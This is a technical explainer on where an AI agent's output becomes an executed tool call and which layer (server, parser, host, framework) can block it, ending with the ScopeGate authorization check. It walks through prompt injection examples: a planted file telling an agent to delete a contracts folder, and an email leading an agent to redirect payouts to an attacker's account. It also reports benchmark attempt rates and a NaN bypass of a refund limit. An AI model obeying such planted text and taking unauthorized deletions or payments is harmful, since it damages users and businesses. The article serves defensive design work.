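# Where an AI agent's text becomes an executable command, and which layer should control that step

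## How an agent's text comes to have effects

A large language model produces text. An AI agent is a program that connects such a model to software that can take actions, such as querying a database, sending an email or deleting a file. The model writes a request for an action in a format that software can parse, another component runs it, and the result returns to the model as more text. Developers call each available action a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share take actions rather than fetch information.

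The point at which an agent's text turns into an effect determines which component can stop a harmful action. For example, a user writes to an agent, "Clear out the old reports in the shared folder." The folder, `/shared/reports`, holds 40 files, and the user has not defined "old". One of the files, a text file that somebody outside the team uploaded, contains an instruction for any agent that opens it to delete the folder `/shared/contracts` as well.

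### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the two companies' guides for developers, describe nearly the same cycle. For the cleanup task it runs like this:

1. The host, meaning the program that runs the loop and holds the credentials, sends the model the user's sentence and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal description of the arguments it accepts.
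2. The model writes either an ordinary reply or a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. A sensible opening call would list the files in the folder. At this moment the call is only a proposal, and nothing has run.
3. Software parses the model's output and picks out the tool name and the arguments.
4. The host runs the function, or hands the call to something that will.
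5. The host sends the result back to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a reply with no tool call in it.

Anthropic states that the model never runs anything on its own. When an agent reports that it has deleted some files, that report is also generated text. AI Engineer's *Structured Outputs and Tool Calling* therefore distinguishes between the action a model proposes, the operation an application accepts, and the effect somebody later observes. Only looking inside the folder can confirm that the files are gone.

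Returning results to the agent in step 5 matters as much as sending its commands out. When the agent opens a report, the report's contents join the same stream of text as the user's instruction.

### The layers

Six layers can stand between the model's tokens and a change in the world.

| Layer | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The conversation, the tool descriptions and earlier results, as tokens | More tokens, some of which may spell out a tool call |
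| Inference server | The host's request, then the model's raw output | A message with the tool name and arguments in separate fields |
| Host | That message | A call to its own code, a message to a tool server, or a command to the operating system |
| Tool server | A tool name, arguments and any credential sent with them | A file operation, a query or a web request, and afterwards a result |
| Operating system | Requests from a process that runs under some user account | Changes to files, processes and network connections |
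| Remote service | A network request with a key or access token | A change in its own records, such as a payment or a deleted cloud file |

Few actions cross all six. A host can delete a local file without a tool server, and it may send a payment directly to the payment company.

Every tool call passes through the inference server, but the server usually has no means of executing it. vLLM is a widely used open-source inference server. Its documentation page, *Tool Calling*, describes how the software extracts calls from the model's raw text, using token formats that vary by model, and leaves the calling application to handle them.

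The host has the most context. Many hosts reach tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for messages between them. Under MCP's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policy, handles the user's authorization decisions and keeps the full conversation, while each tool server gets only the context it needs. This protects the user's privacy, but it also prevents the server from comparing a deletion with what the user originally wrote.

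### Where text gains power

The planted sentence about `/shared/contracts` causes a deletion only when a component with permission to delete that folder parses the words and acts on them. It has no effect while it is stored in a file or when the model repeats it.

The place to look for these effects is therefore wherever the agent's credentials are. *Execution Surfaces, Identity, and Approval Boundaries*, an article for developers in the newsletter The Agent Stack, lists the usual forms: a user's access token, a service account, an API key, a browser cookie, a database login, and a mounted file system. The same tool can be harmless or dangerous depending on which of these it uses. For example, a browser can read a bank's home page without cookies, but it can also move money if it has a live session.

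An agent's text can take effect at more than one layer. Anthropic runs web searches, web fetches and some code execution on its own servers. These operations have usually finished before the response reaches the host, so a check in the host comes too late to stop them. Further downstream, a host may pass a string to a command shell, which parses it again under its own rules and starts other programs. A tool server may pass a query to a database, which has its own parser and permissions.

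*AGENTCAP* (2026), a proposal for an authorization layer, describes how agents tend to merge two steps that conventional systems keep separate: proposing an action and authorizing it. They merge because the model selects calls while the credentials behind them often stay valid for a whole session. Surapani and colleagues observe that the chooser of the action, the person who asked, the holder of the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. In the cleanup task, these are the model, the employee, the host and the storage system. The storage system receives a valid credential and a path, but no information about who proposed the path.

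*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls the line between a model's decision and the event itself the "execution boundary", and argues that enforcement is possible only there. Its evidence includes an MCP experiment that measured the rate of unauthorized tool calls. The rate was 48.5 to 68.5 percent with control by prompt alone, 4.0 to 37.0 percent when the prompt listed the permitted tools, and zero when a filter removed forbidden tools from the tool list before the model received it. The zero is close to what such a filter guarantees by design, and the filter doesn't control what the model asks the remaining tools to do. The other two results are more informative because they show that instructing the model reduces bad calls without ruling them out.

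### One request in three forms

Suppose the agent has listed the folder and the model has settled on "last modified before 1 January 2026" as its reading of "old". In OpenAI's format the proposal reaches the host as a function call:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_17",
  "name": "delete_files",
  "arguments": "{\"folder\": \"/shared/reports\", \"modified_before\": \"2026-01-01\"}"
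}
```

The arguments are a string that itself contains JSON, so the host has to parse them before it can use them or check them. If `delete_files` belongs to a separate tool server, the host turns the call into an MCP message, in the form that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_files",
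    "arguments": {
      "folder": "/shared/reports",
      "modified_before": "2026-01-01"
    }
  }
}
```

A real message also includes the protocol version and client details. The July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions, so the tool server must handle each request without relying on the connection to retain information from earlier ones.

An agent with access to a shell could propose this instead:

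```sh
find /shared/reports -type f ! -newermt 2026-01-01 -delete
```

The command deletes every file in the folder and its subfolders that has not been modified since the start of 2026. The two JSON forms name an operation and leave whoever wrote `delete_files` to decide how to carry it out. The shell command specifies how to do the deletion, but it arrives as one string, so a program must understand the syntax of `find` to identify the affected folder. Sandboxes avoid some of that difficulty by limiting what running code can reach.

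### The planted instruction

The agent may open a report to judge whether it is out of date. Eventually it opens the uploaded file, and the model writes another proposal in the same form as the earlier one, but with the folder changed to `/shared/contracts`.

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads to make it act for someone other than its user. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes the model following the embedded instructions as if the user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, December 2025), an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the problem is hard to fix. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field. Programmers can prevent this by building the query so that the database always treats the field's contents as data. A language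 model doesn't separate instructions from data and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

The proposal to delete the contracts is well formed because the tool exists and the folder name is a string, as the schema requires. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) gives the example of a payment agent, where a schema can reject a malformed account number but cannot determine whether the agent may pay a well-formed one. If the host's service account can write anywhere under `/shared` and nothing else checks the call, the call will delete the contracts.

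The uploader had no right to delete that folder, but the host did. Security engineers call a program in the host's position a confused deputy. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

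Hardy argued that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own license, and had no way to specify which to use for each file. His remedy was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The compiler would write its statistics through one capability and the debugging output through another that the user had supplied. The user could then not have made the compiler write to the billing file just by naming it.

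David C calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy, whereas Mellafe Zuvic applies the label to the runtime around the model. The label seems to fit the runtime better, because the runtime holds the credentials and its ordinary code can refuse a call. Both advise putting deterministic safeguards outside the model. A host with a capability for only `/shared/reports` could not delete the contracts, whatever the model wrote.

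### Complete mediation

The older principle behind this advice is complete mediation, which comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It means that a system checks every access to every object for authority. They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be wary of remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

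An agent's proposal to delete old reports and its proposal to delete the contracts come from the same model, through the same host, under the same credential. Even an operating system that perfectly identifies the source of each request cannot use that to tell them apart. If the host remembers an approval for the whole session, it also relies on the kind of stored authorization result that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted.

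Applied to agents, the principle separates two decisions that are easily confused. Capability gating determines in advance which tools an agent can call. Per-call authorization determines whether a particular call, with its argument values, may go ahead. Mellafe Zuvic found that three popular frameworks include capability gating by default but not per-call authorization. Only per-call authorization can treat a `delete_files` call on `/shared/reports` differently from one on `/shared/contracts`.

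Dongol's design sends every tool call, including every read of untrusted content, through a trusted monitor. Such a monitor can apply a rule that withdraws the risky tools as soon as the agent reads anything an outsider might have written. Dongol proves that, for agents that fix their plan before they read, this rule prevents injected calls from causing additional leaks of the user's data. The proof does not cover destructive acts such as deletion. The rule can also stop an agent from finishing its task. In the cleanup task, an agent that had to open the reports to judge their age would lose `delete_files` at the first one.

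### Three checks on a proposal

A check at the point of action can test the proposal in three ways. A scope limit restricts what an action may touch. Intent confirmation checks that the user wants this particular action. A reversibility check determines, before the action runs, whether anyone could undo it. A proposal can pass any one of these and fail the others. Deleting the contracts, for example, might be fully reversible from a backup but still out of scope and unwanted.

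The two JSON forms make it easy to limit which folders the agent can change. The folder has its own field, so a few lines of code can check it against a list of permitted folders and refuse `/shared/contracts`. Limiting the shell command requires either a parser that understands it or an operating system account that cannot write outside the permitted folders. In all three forms, the limit doesn't protect the reports themselves, because all 40 files, including any that belong to colleagues, are in a permitted folder.

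Intent is harder, because the user's sentence appears in none of the three forms, and the date in them came from the model. Suppose that date selects 31 of the 40 files. A user who meant "reports that a newer version has replaced" might have wanted only 12 of them deleted, and one who meant "move them to the archive" wanted none deleted. The host can show the user the proposal and ask for approval, but the protection depends on what that approval covers. Dongol describes an email agent whose user approves a reply, but the approval allows the next send to have any contents. An injected call runs first, uses up the approval and sends private data. If the approval covers only the exact arguments, the monitor blocks any injected message that differs from the approved reply. Similarly, in the cleanup task, approval to delete files in general would also cover the contracts.

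Neither JSON form shows whether the deletion can be undone. `delete_files` might move files to a recycle bin or erase them, and the model has only the tool's description to go on, since it never receives the code. The shell command's effect is clearer and worse, because `-delete` bypasses the desktop's recycle bin and recovery depends on whether the storage operators keep snapshots or backups. The Agent Stack lists "Can it be undone?" among the questions an approval request should answer for the user. Neither the user nor the model supplied that information, so the host would need to get it from the storage system, which received only a path and a command.

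## How tokens are parsed into a tool call

The host's request reaches the inference server as structured data, but a model accepts only a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The server must convert the request into tokens, then convert the model's output tokens back into structured data. A mistake in either conversion can lose or change a tool call, and in 2025 one server had a flaw that could make it run part of a call immediately.

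### The chat template

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes the chat template as the code that turns a list of messages and their roles into tokens. The template puts special tokens around each message. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines special tokens as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure rather than meaning. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model then generates tokens until it produces an end marker.

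Tool schemas go into the same prompt. In the layout that *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) documents for a recent on-device model, the system prompt contains a JSON object for each tool. For the cleanup task, such an object might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_files",
  "description": "Delete the files in a folder.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "folder": {"type": "string"},
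      "modified_before": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["folder"]
  }
}
```

Muse Glimmer's prompt also lists the valid recipients for the model's messages: `self` for reasoning, `user` for the final answer, and an entry for each tool function. The model must address only these recipients, but the list is just text in the prompt, so the model can write a name that isn't on it unless other software enforces the list.

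Template errors can break tool calls before the model writes anything. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer debugged tool calling for Kimi K2, an open-weight model. At first the server parsed only 218 of more than 1,200 potential calls. One cause was that the template mishandled message content that arrived as a list instead of a string, and the malformed prompt disrupted the model's output.

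### One call in the Harmony format

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes Harmony, the chat format that OpenAI used to train its open-weight gpt-oss models. Every message goes to a channel that indicates who should see it: `analysis` for reasoning, `commentary` for function calls and `final` for answers to the user. In the cleanup task, the model might first write a sentence of reasoning in the `analysis` channel. It would then write the call, piece by piece:

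| What the model writes | Text in the example | What the parser takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Channel marker and channel name | `commentary` | This is neither reasoning nor a final answer |
| Recipient | `to=functions.delete_files` | The tool is `delete_files` |
| Constrain marker and format name | `json` | The body should be JSON |
| Message marker and body | `{"folder": "/shared/reports", "modified_before": "2026-01-01"}` | The arguments |
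| Call token | (none) | The message is complete and is a tool call |

The constrain marker is a label that the model writes and the parser reads. Despite its name, it doesn't restrict anything by itself. A short Harmony parser in vLLM assumes JSON if the label is missing. It takes whatever follows `functions.` as the tool name, then decodes the body and re-encodes it to check that it is valid JSON.

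That parser doesn't check whether the tool name matches one in the request, but some layer should. In OpenAI's example, the sample prompt declares a tool called `get_current_weather`, and the sample response calls `get_weather`. This is probably a mistake in the documentation, but a parser would still extract a well-formed call to a tool that doesn't exist.

Servers usually convert the finished message to one of OpenAI's general API formats. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026), which tests the models on coding tasks, has the host read the Harmony tokens directly, because the conversion may distort the model's output.

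### The same call in other formats

Other models write the same call differently. Qwen2.5 puts JSON between an opening and a closing tag. Without the tags, the call looks like this:

```json
{"name": "delete_files", "arguments": {"folder": "/shared/reports", "modified_before": "2026-01-01"}}
```

Llama 4 writes a Python list of function calls:

```python
[delete_files(folder="/shared/reports", modified_before="2026-01-01")]
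```

The second format looks like a program, but the parser should read it without executing it. After parsing, the host should get the same tool name and arguments from all three formats.

NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)*, part of the manual for the company's model-serving software, lists which parser each model needs. DeepSeek's models alone need four, because their tool-call format changed between versions 3, 3.1, 3.2 and 4.

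A mismatched parser often fails without an error message. In Red Hat's example, a parser that looks for the label `arguments` when the model writes `parameters` may pass on an empty set of values, and the tool then runs with the wrong input. With `delete_files`, the host could detect that the required folder is missing, but a tool that defaults to the current folder would give no such warning.

Red Hat also describes parsers that take arguments from the model's reasoning instead of from the call. If the model considers deleting `/shared/contracts` and decides against it, such a parser could still turn the deletion into a proposed call.

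### Finding a call in finished text

Early agents had no marker tokens. ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, had the model alternate between reasoning and actions in ordinary text. Agent frameworks that adopted it typically asked the model to write a line beginning "Action:" with the tool's name, then a line with the input. They found those lines by matching text patterns. The framework missed a call if the model left out a colon, and it could mistake similarly formatted lines in a document the model was quoting for a call.

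Marker tokens reduce the second problem. vLLM's Harmony parser requires token IDs, the numbers that identify entries in the vocabulary, instead of text. If the server encodes outside text as ordinary characters, text that spells out a marker has different IDs from the marker itself. This protects against accidental matches and crude forgeries, but a model that has followed a planted instruction can still write the real marker.

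In both approaches the model generates text without constraints, and the parser can detect a broken call only after the model has produced it.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents some broken calls by limiting which token the model can produce next. At each step, a model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z<sub>i</sub>*. The server converts the scores into probabilities:

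*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*)

The server builds a grammar from the tool's schema and tracks where the output stands in it. If a token would break the grammar, the server sets that token's score to minus infinity, so its probability becomes zero. After `"folder":`, for example, the schema requires a string, so the model can open a quotation mark but cannot write a digit.

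An agent also needs to write ordinary text, and each tool has its own schema. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a grammar engine that lets the model write freely until it outputs a tag, such as the one that opens a call to `delete_files`. The engine then applies that tool's grammar until the call ends, and the model returns to free text. The engine prepares a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for its predecessor, and slows the whole response by at most 6 percent, so speed is no longer much of a reason to leave calls unconstrained.

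Constraints can also block calls by accident. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, studied agents whose final reply had to follow a JSON schema. The server applied that schema from the first token, so the models could not write the marker that opens a tool call. Several open-weight models stopped calling tools but still returned valid JSON. In the cleanup task, such an agent could return a summary of deleted files without having deleted any. The proposed remedy is to run the tools in a first pass without the schema and apply it only when the model writes the final reply.

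### What vLLM enforces

Two settings in the host's request determine most of what vLLM enforces. `tool_choice` controls whether the model may or must call a tool, and `strict`, which the host sets for each tool, asks for arguments that match the schema. For models with a suitable grammar, the current code in vLLM works as follows:

| `tool_choice` | What the model can write | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
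| `none` | Anything, but the server returns no tool calls | Not applicable |
| `auto`, no strict tools | Anything; the parser looks for calls afterwards | Unconstrained |
| `auto`, at least one strict tool | Text or calls, and any call must have the right format and an offered tool's name | Follow the schema for strict tools only |
| `required` | At least one call in the right format | Follow the schema for strict tools only |
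| A named tool | One call to that tool | Follow the schema if the tool is strict |

By default, vLLM does not constrain tool calls when a host uses `auto` and leaves `strict` unset. The server's operator can change this by setting a server-wide level that enforces every tool's schema. If a request forbids parallel calls, vLLM also constrains the format of calls, but not their arguments.

The same code still has a version of the problem with JSON replies. Under `auto` with no strict tools, a required reply format takes precedence and can make tool calls impossible. If at least one tool is strict, the server can combine the two grammars to allow either a call or a formatted reply.

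How much `strict` guarantees also depends on the model. For Kimi K3, vLLM's grammar lets the model repeat an argument. If the schema has required arguments, the grammar requires only that the call contain any one argument, so a `delete_files` call with a date but without the required folder could pass.

Other servers have different defaults. NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)* explains that Dynamo normally applies a tool's schema when the host has left `strict` unset. However, the TensorRT-LLM engine ignores these constraints under its default settings. Dynamo may also relax part of a schema that its grammar cannot express. The same request can thus get full, partial or no enforcement, and the finished call looks the same in each case, so a host that depends on the schema should validate the arguments itself.

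### What a valid call leaves open

Checking a call's structure can confirm, at most, that the tool exists, that the required arguments are present and that each value has the right type. Li and colleagues tested how often structurally valid calls were also correct, using the XGrammar-2 engine on BFCL-v3, a benchmark of prompts and tools. When the engine constrained the output, every call matched its schema. Llama-3.1-70B's rate of correct calls rose from 45.60 to 86.41 percent, mostly because malformed calls disappeared. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B's rate rose from 6.07 to 32.84 percent, so about two-thirds of its results were still wrong.

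Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may well choose better, but the schema would not be the reason.

Consider a user who asks an agent to delete last year's draft budget. The tool takes one argument, `path`, which must be a string. The folder contains `budget-2025-draft.txt` and `budget-2025.txt`, and the model writes:

```json
{"path": "/shared/reports/budget-2025.txt"}
```

The call passes the strictest settings and deletes the final budget. The correct call would have had exactly the same structure.

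A host can list the permitted paths in the schema as the only allowed values, and a grammar can then prevent the model from writing any other path. vLLM's grammar for Kimi K3 does this for lists of up to 256 strings. The list could exclude the contracts folder, but some other software would have to build it, and the model could still choose the wrong file from it. The host would have to decide separately whether the agent has authority to delete that file.

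The `required` setting can make a wrong action more likely. A careful agent told to "Clear out the old reports" might ask what "old" means. But if the model has to call a tool and the host offers none for asking questions, it must do something with the folder instead.

### When the parser runs the text

A parser handles text that an attacker may have influenced, so a flaw in the parser can be as serious as a flaw in a tool. vLLM's parser for the Qwen3-Coder model had such a flaw in 2025 (CVE-2025-9141).

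Qwen3-Coder writes its arguments as text between XML tags. The parser receives the number 31 as the characters "31" and has to convert them, normally by looking up the argument's type in the schema. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that the parser used Python's `eval()` function when it didn't recognize the type. `eval()` runs a string as Python code and returns the result, so it converts "31" to the number 31, but it also runs any expression that starts another program.

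The flaw could be exploited only when the server had automatic tool calling switched on, it used the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the schema had no recognized type for the argument. An attacker then only had to get the model to put code into that argument. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and classes it as deserialization of untrusted data, meaning that a program rebuilt values from text unsafely.

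The code ran on the inference server, with the server's permissions, before the host had received a proposal, which reverses the usual order. Even if the host had limited `delete_files` to one folder and asked the user to approve every deletion, neither check would have run.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw as important rather than critical because an attacker needed valid login credentials. That reasoning seems weaker for agents, because an agent's host has valid credentials and regularly sends the server text that strangers wrote. Someone without an account might have reached `eval()` by uploading a file to the shared folder, if text in the file had led the model to copy code into an argument.

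vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.10.1.1. The general remedy is to replace `eval()` with a function that recognizes only plain values, such as numbers, strings and lists, and to leave anything else as a string. Python has a function for this, `ast.literal_eval()`. Declaring a type for every argument would have avoided this particular path, but a parser shouldn't depend on tidy schemas for its safety. Constrained decoding wouldn't reliably have helped either, since a valid string can contain any code.

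### Repairing or rejecting a broken call

Most broken calls are accidents. eous (2026), in *[Bugfix] Sanitize malformed tool call recipients in Harmony parser*, reported that gpt-oss models sometimes put a channel marker directly after the tool name, where a space and the constrain marker should be. The parser read the name as `bash` followed by the marker and the word `commentary`, and no host has a tool with that name. The proposed change to vLLM strips the extra text, leaving `bash`.

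The case for repair is that rejection often loses a call whose meaning is obvious. In the Kimi K2 case, part of the shortfall came from a parser that was too strict about call IDs. vLLM found that the parser sometimes failed on syntactically correct calls, often because of the earlier conversation the host had sent. Users on vLLM's forum reported a harsher rejection in *HarmonyError*, where one unexpected token made the parser raise an error partway through a response.

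The current Harmony parser in vLLM tolerates more malformed output. It cleans up recipient names before using them. If the arguments aren't valid JSON, it passes them to the host unchanged, and if it cannot parse the output at all, it returns everything as an ordinary answer.

Returning a failed call as an answer can stop a task early, because a host usually treats a reply without a tool call as the end of the task. A LangChain user describes this in *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*. After about five successful tool calls, the agent would produce a raw Harmony call, which the framework accepted as the final answer. The run ended early but did no damage.

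A bad repair can do more harm. Suppose the model reaches its output limit partway through a deletion, leaving this:

```text
{"folder": "/shared/reports"
```

Adding the missing brace makes the incomplete call valid, because `folder` is the only required argument. But the model hadn't yet written the date, and without it `delete_files` would delete all 40 reports instead of the intended 31. vLLM's newer parsers drop incomplete calls like this, which is safer than repairing them.

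Stripping a stray marker from `bash` is different, because the result matches exactly one available tool and the arguments stay as the model wrote them. A reasonable rule would allow repairs only where one reading is possible and no argument changes. Otherwise, the host can send the error back to the model, which can rewrite the call. This takes a few seconds, an acceptable delay when the call deletes something.

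The host can apply such a rule only if the parser reports the repair. In NVIDIA's sample response, each tool call has an ID, a type, a name and arguments, but no field showing that the parser changed something. Any parser that makes repairs should therefore at least log the original text, so that someone investigating a wrong deletion can tell whether the model or the parser produced the call.

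## What agent frameworks check before they run a call

After the parser extracts a tool name and arguments, many developers leave the next step to an agent framework, a library that supplies the agent loop and runs the tools. By default, popular frameworks check that the tool exists, and usually that the arguments have the right types, then run the tool without authorizing each call individually.

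### From a name to a running function

LangChain is a popular framework, and LangGraph is the library underneath it that executes an agent's steps. LangChain's *ToolNode* documents the LangGraph component that runs tools. In simplified form, its default behavior is:

```python
def dispatch(call, tools_by_name):
    tool = tools_by_name.get(call["name"])
    if tool is None:
        return "Error: no such tool"
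    try:
        args = tool.check_types(call["args"])
    except ValidationError as error:
        return str(error)
    return tool.run(args)
```

If an argument is invalid, the model gets an error message and can correct the call. If the tool itself fails, the error goes to the developer's code instead.

LangChain's older agents parse the model's message in a separate step before running a call. Supermodel Tools' *parse_ai_message_to_tool_action()* reproduces the parser's source code. When the message has no ready-made list of calls, the parser reads the raw arguments as JSON and treats an empty string as no arguments. A tool with no required arguments would then run on its default values.

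LlamaIndex, another framework, also looks tools up by name. Mellafe Zuvic found that if the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns a not-found message to the model and raises no security event. An agent under attack could therefore keep trying to call a tool the developer had withheld, and nobody would know unless the developer had added logging.

### A call that passes one check and should fail the other

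Consider an agent that handles payments for an online shop. One of its tools, `update_payout_account`, changes the account that receives the shop's earnings. The shop has verified only one account, `acct_MERCHANT_001`. An attacker emails the shop, posing as its finance department, and asks for a routine update to the bank details. The model writes:

```json
{
  "name": "update_payout_account",
  "args": {"account": "acct_ATTACKER_999"}
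}
```

This call passes capability gating because the developer gave the agent the tool, and it passes the type check because the account is a string. It should fail per-call authorization because the shop never verified that account.

The call doesn't show which accounts the shop has verified, so other software has to keep a list of them and check the call against it. That list has to come from somewhere other than the model, or the email that changed the call could change the list too.

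A developer could list the verified accounts in the tool's schema as the only permitted values, but this would stop the call only if the framework enforces the schema every time. According to Mellafe Zuvic, LangChain validates the form of the input "in common cases", so the developer would need to confirm that it does so for a given tool.

### The audit of three frameworks

Mellafe Zuvic audited specific versions of the public source code for LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. By default, none of the three ran a deterministic, fail-closed check on the argument values between the model's call and its effect.

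| Framework | What it restricts by default | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Which tools the agent can call, and usually the argument types | All argument values; callbacks can observe a call but cannot veto it |
| LlamaIndex | Which tools the agent can call | All argument values; a person reviews a call only if the tool's author built in that step |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Which actions the agent can take, within the limits of the API key | Values such as the amount, currency, customer, payment and redirect address |

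Mellafe Zuvic tested the gap in running code by passing the attacker's payout call through LangChain's normal dispatch to a simulated shop. The call changed the account, and a companion test in LlamaIndex had the same result. The finding for Stripe comes from reading the code.

Stripe offers a useful limit outside the toolkit, a restricted API key whose permissions determine which tools the agent gets. Stripe strongly recommends connecting the toolkit with one. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* presents these keys as a way to control what a key can do as well as who holds it. Because Stripe's servers enforce the permissions, they still apply when an attacker has manipulated the host. But the permissions cover types of operation, so a key that allows refunds allows them whether or not the shop owes them.

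The audit has several limits. One researcher carried it out and wrote the proposed remedy. It covers particular versions of three frameworks that change often. It excludes Stripe's remote MCP server, whose code isn't public and which may add its own checks. Mellafe Zuvic describes the results as design choices that leave authorization to the developer and doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the products.

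The main finding is still easy to verify. LangChain's reference page for `ToolNode` links to a different version of the code from the one in the audit, and in that version `wrap_tool_call`, the hook that could block a call, is also empty by default.

### How often models attempt such calls

The missing check matters only if models write calls it would stop. A companion benchmark by Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action at a mean rate of 60.3%, and the 15 flagship models at 18.9%.

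These rates measure attempts, not breaches. The benchmark ran in a sandbox that blocked real effects. A deployment with a good per-call check could have the same attempt rate without losing any money.

Individual models also varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the action every time, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, and some flagships had high rates. The source gives no confidence intervals for the two means, and the author chose which models to class as cheaper based on their cost and suitability for high-volume work.

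How the attacker words the request can matter as much as the model. Gemma 3 12B never attempted the forbidden action when given a crude instruction, so a developer who tested only that wording would have concluded that the model was safe. But it attempted the same action in 57.1 percent of trials when the action appeared to be part of the task. The same change in wording raised GLM-4.7's rate from 28.3 to 100 percent.

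A framework's defaults have to cover all of these models. Deep Agents, a ready-made agent from LangChain, works with any model that supports tool calling. A developer can therefore switch from a flagship model to a cheaper one without changing anything else, and the agent may then attempt far more unauthorized calls with the same lack of checks.

### ScopeGate and the payout call

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed remedy is ScopeGate, a function that receives each proposed call and returns either "allow" or "deny". No language model takes part in the decision. A human operator writes the policy and stores it out of the model's reach. For the shop, it might look like this:

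```json
{
  "update_payout_account": {
    "allowed_args": {"account": ["acct_MERCHANT_001"]},
    "needs_idempotency": true
  },
  "issue_refund": {
    "amount_field": "amount",
    "ceiling": 200,
    "needs_idempotency": true
  }
}
```

A simplified Python version of the algorithm is short:

```python
def decide(call, context, policy):
    try:
        name, args = call["name"], call["args"]
        if name not in policy:
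            return "deny: scope"
        rule = policy[name]
        for arg, allowed in rule.get("allowed_args", {}).items():
            if args[arg] not in allowed:
                return "deny: authorization"
        if "ceiling" in rule:
            amount = args[rule["amount_field"]]
            if not (math.isfinite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= rule["ceiling"]):
                return "deny: money"
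        if rule.get("needs_idempotency") and not context.get("idempotency_key"):
            return "deny: idempotency"
        return "allow"
    except Exception:
        return "deny: error"
```

The attacker's payout call gets as far as the second stage:

1. Scope: The policy lists `update_payout_account`, so the call continues. A misspelled tool name, or a tool that the operator never listed, would fail here.
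2. Authorization: The policy permits one value for `account`, and `acct_ATTACKER_999` is a different one. ScopeGate denies the call and the tool never runs.
3. Money: This stage applies only to tools that move money. A refund of 5,000 would fail here because the ceiling is 200.
4. Idempotency: An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. ScopeGate requires the host to supply one, which limits the damage if an agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps issuing the same refund.
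5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every stage. If the check itself fails with an error, it denies the call.

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 prepared attacks, including some that used account names with invisible characters or lookalike letters, values of the wrong type, and altered tool names. ScopeGate allowed none of the 48 unauthorized calls. In a second test, a GLM-5.2 model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each denial. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate denied all of them. Of the other 11 rounds, nine produced malformed output and two produced harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed.

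Zero successes in 29 attempts is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if the attempts had been independent, which they weren't, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. For the payout account, the strongest evidence is the algorithm itself, because checking whether a string matches an entry in the list is deterministic.

The prepared attacks also exposed a real bug in an earlier version. Computers use the value NaN, short for "not a number", for the result of an undefined calculation, and any comparison of size with NaN is false. The earlier version used a simple comparison, along these lines:

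```python
if amount > ceiling:
    return "deny: money"
```

If the amount is NaN, the condition is false, so the code doesn't deny the refund. The attack is practical because Python's standard JSON reader accepts `NaN` as a value and LangChain's older parser uses that reader. The corrected version requires the amount to be a finite number within the range, so it rejects NaN. A check should therefore define what it allows and refuse everything else.

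ScopeGate doesn't fully follow that rule itself. It denies tools that the policy doesn't list, but it checks only the arguments that the policy names, so any argument the operator forgets goes unchecked. In the example above, the policy for `issue_refund` caps the amount but doesn't list permitted payments, so the agent could refund the wrong customer any amount up to 200.

The policy can also block legitimate work. If a shop changes banks, ScopeGate will block the new payout account until somebody adds it to the verified list. That is probably right for a payout account, but the same rule would be tedious for a tool that writes to new customers every day. In Mellafe Zuvic's main test of legitimate calls, ScopeGate allowed all ten, but ten cases are too few to estimate how often it would block such calls.

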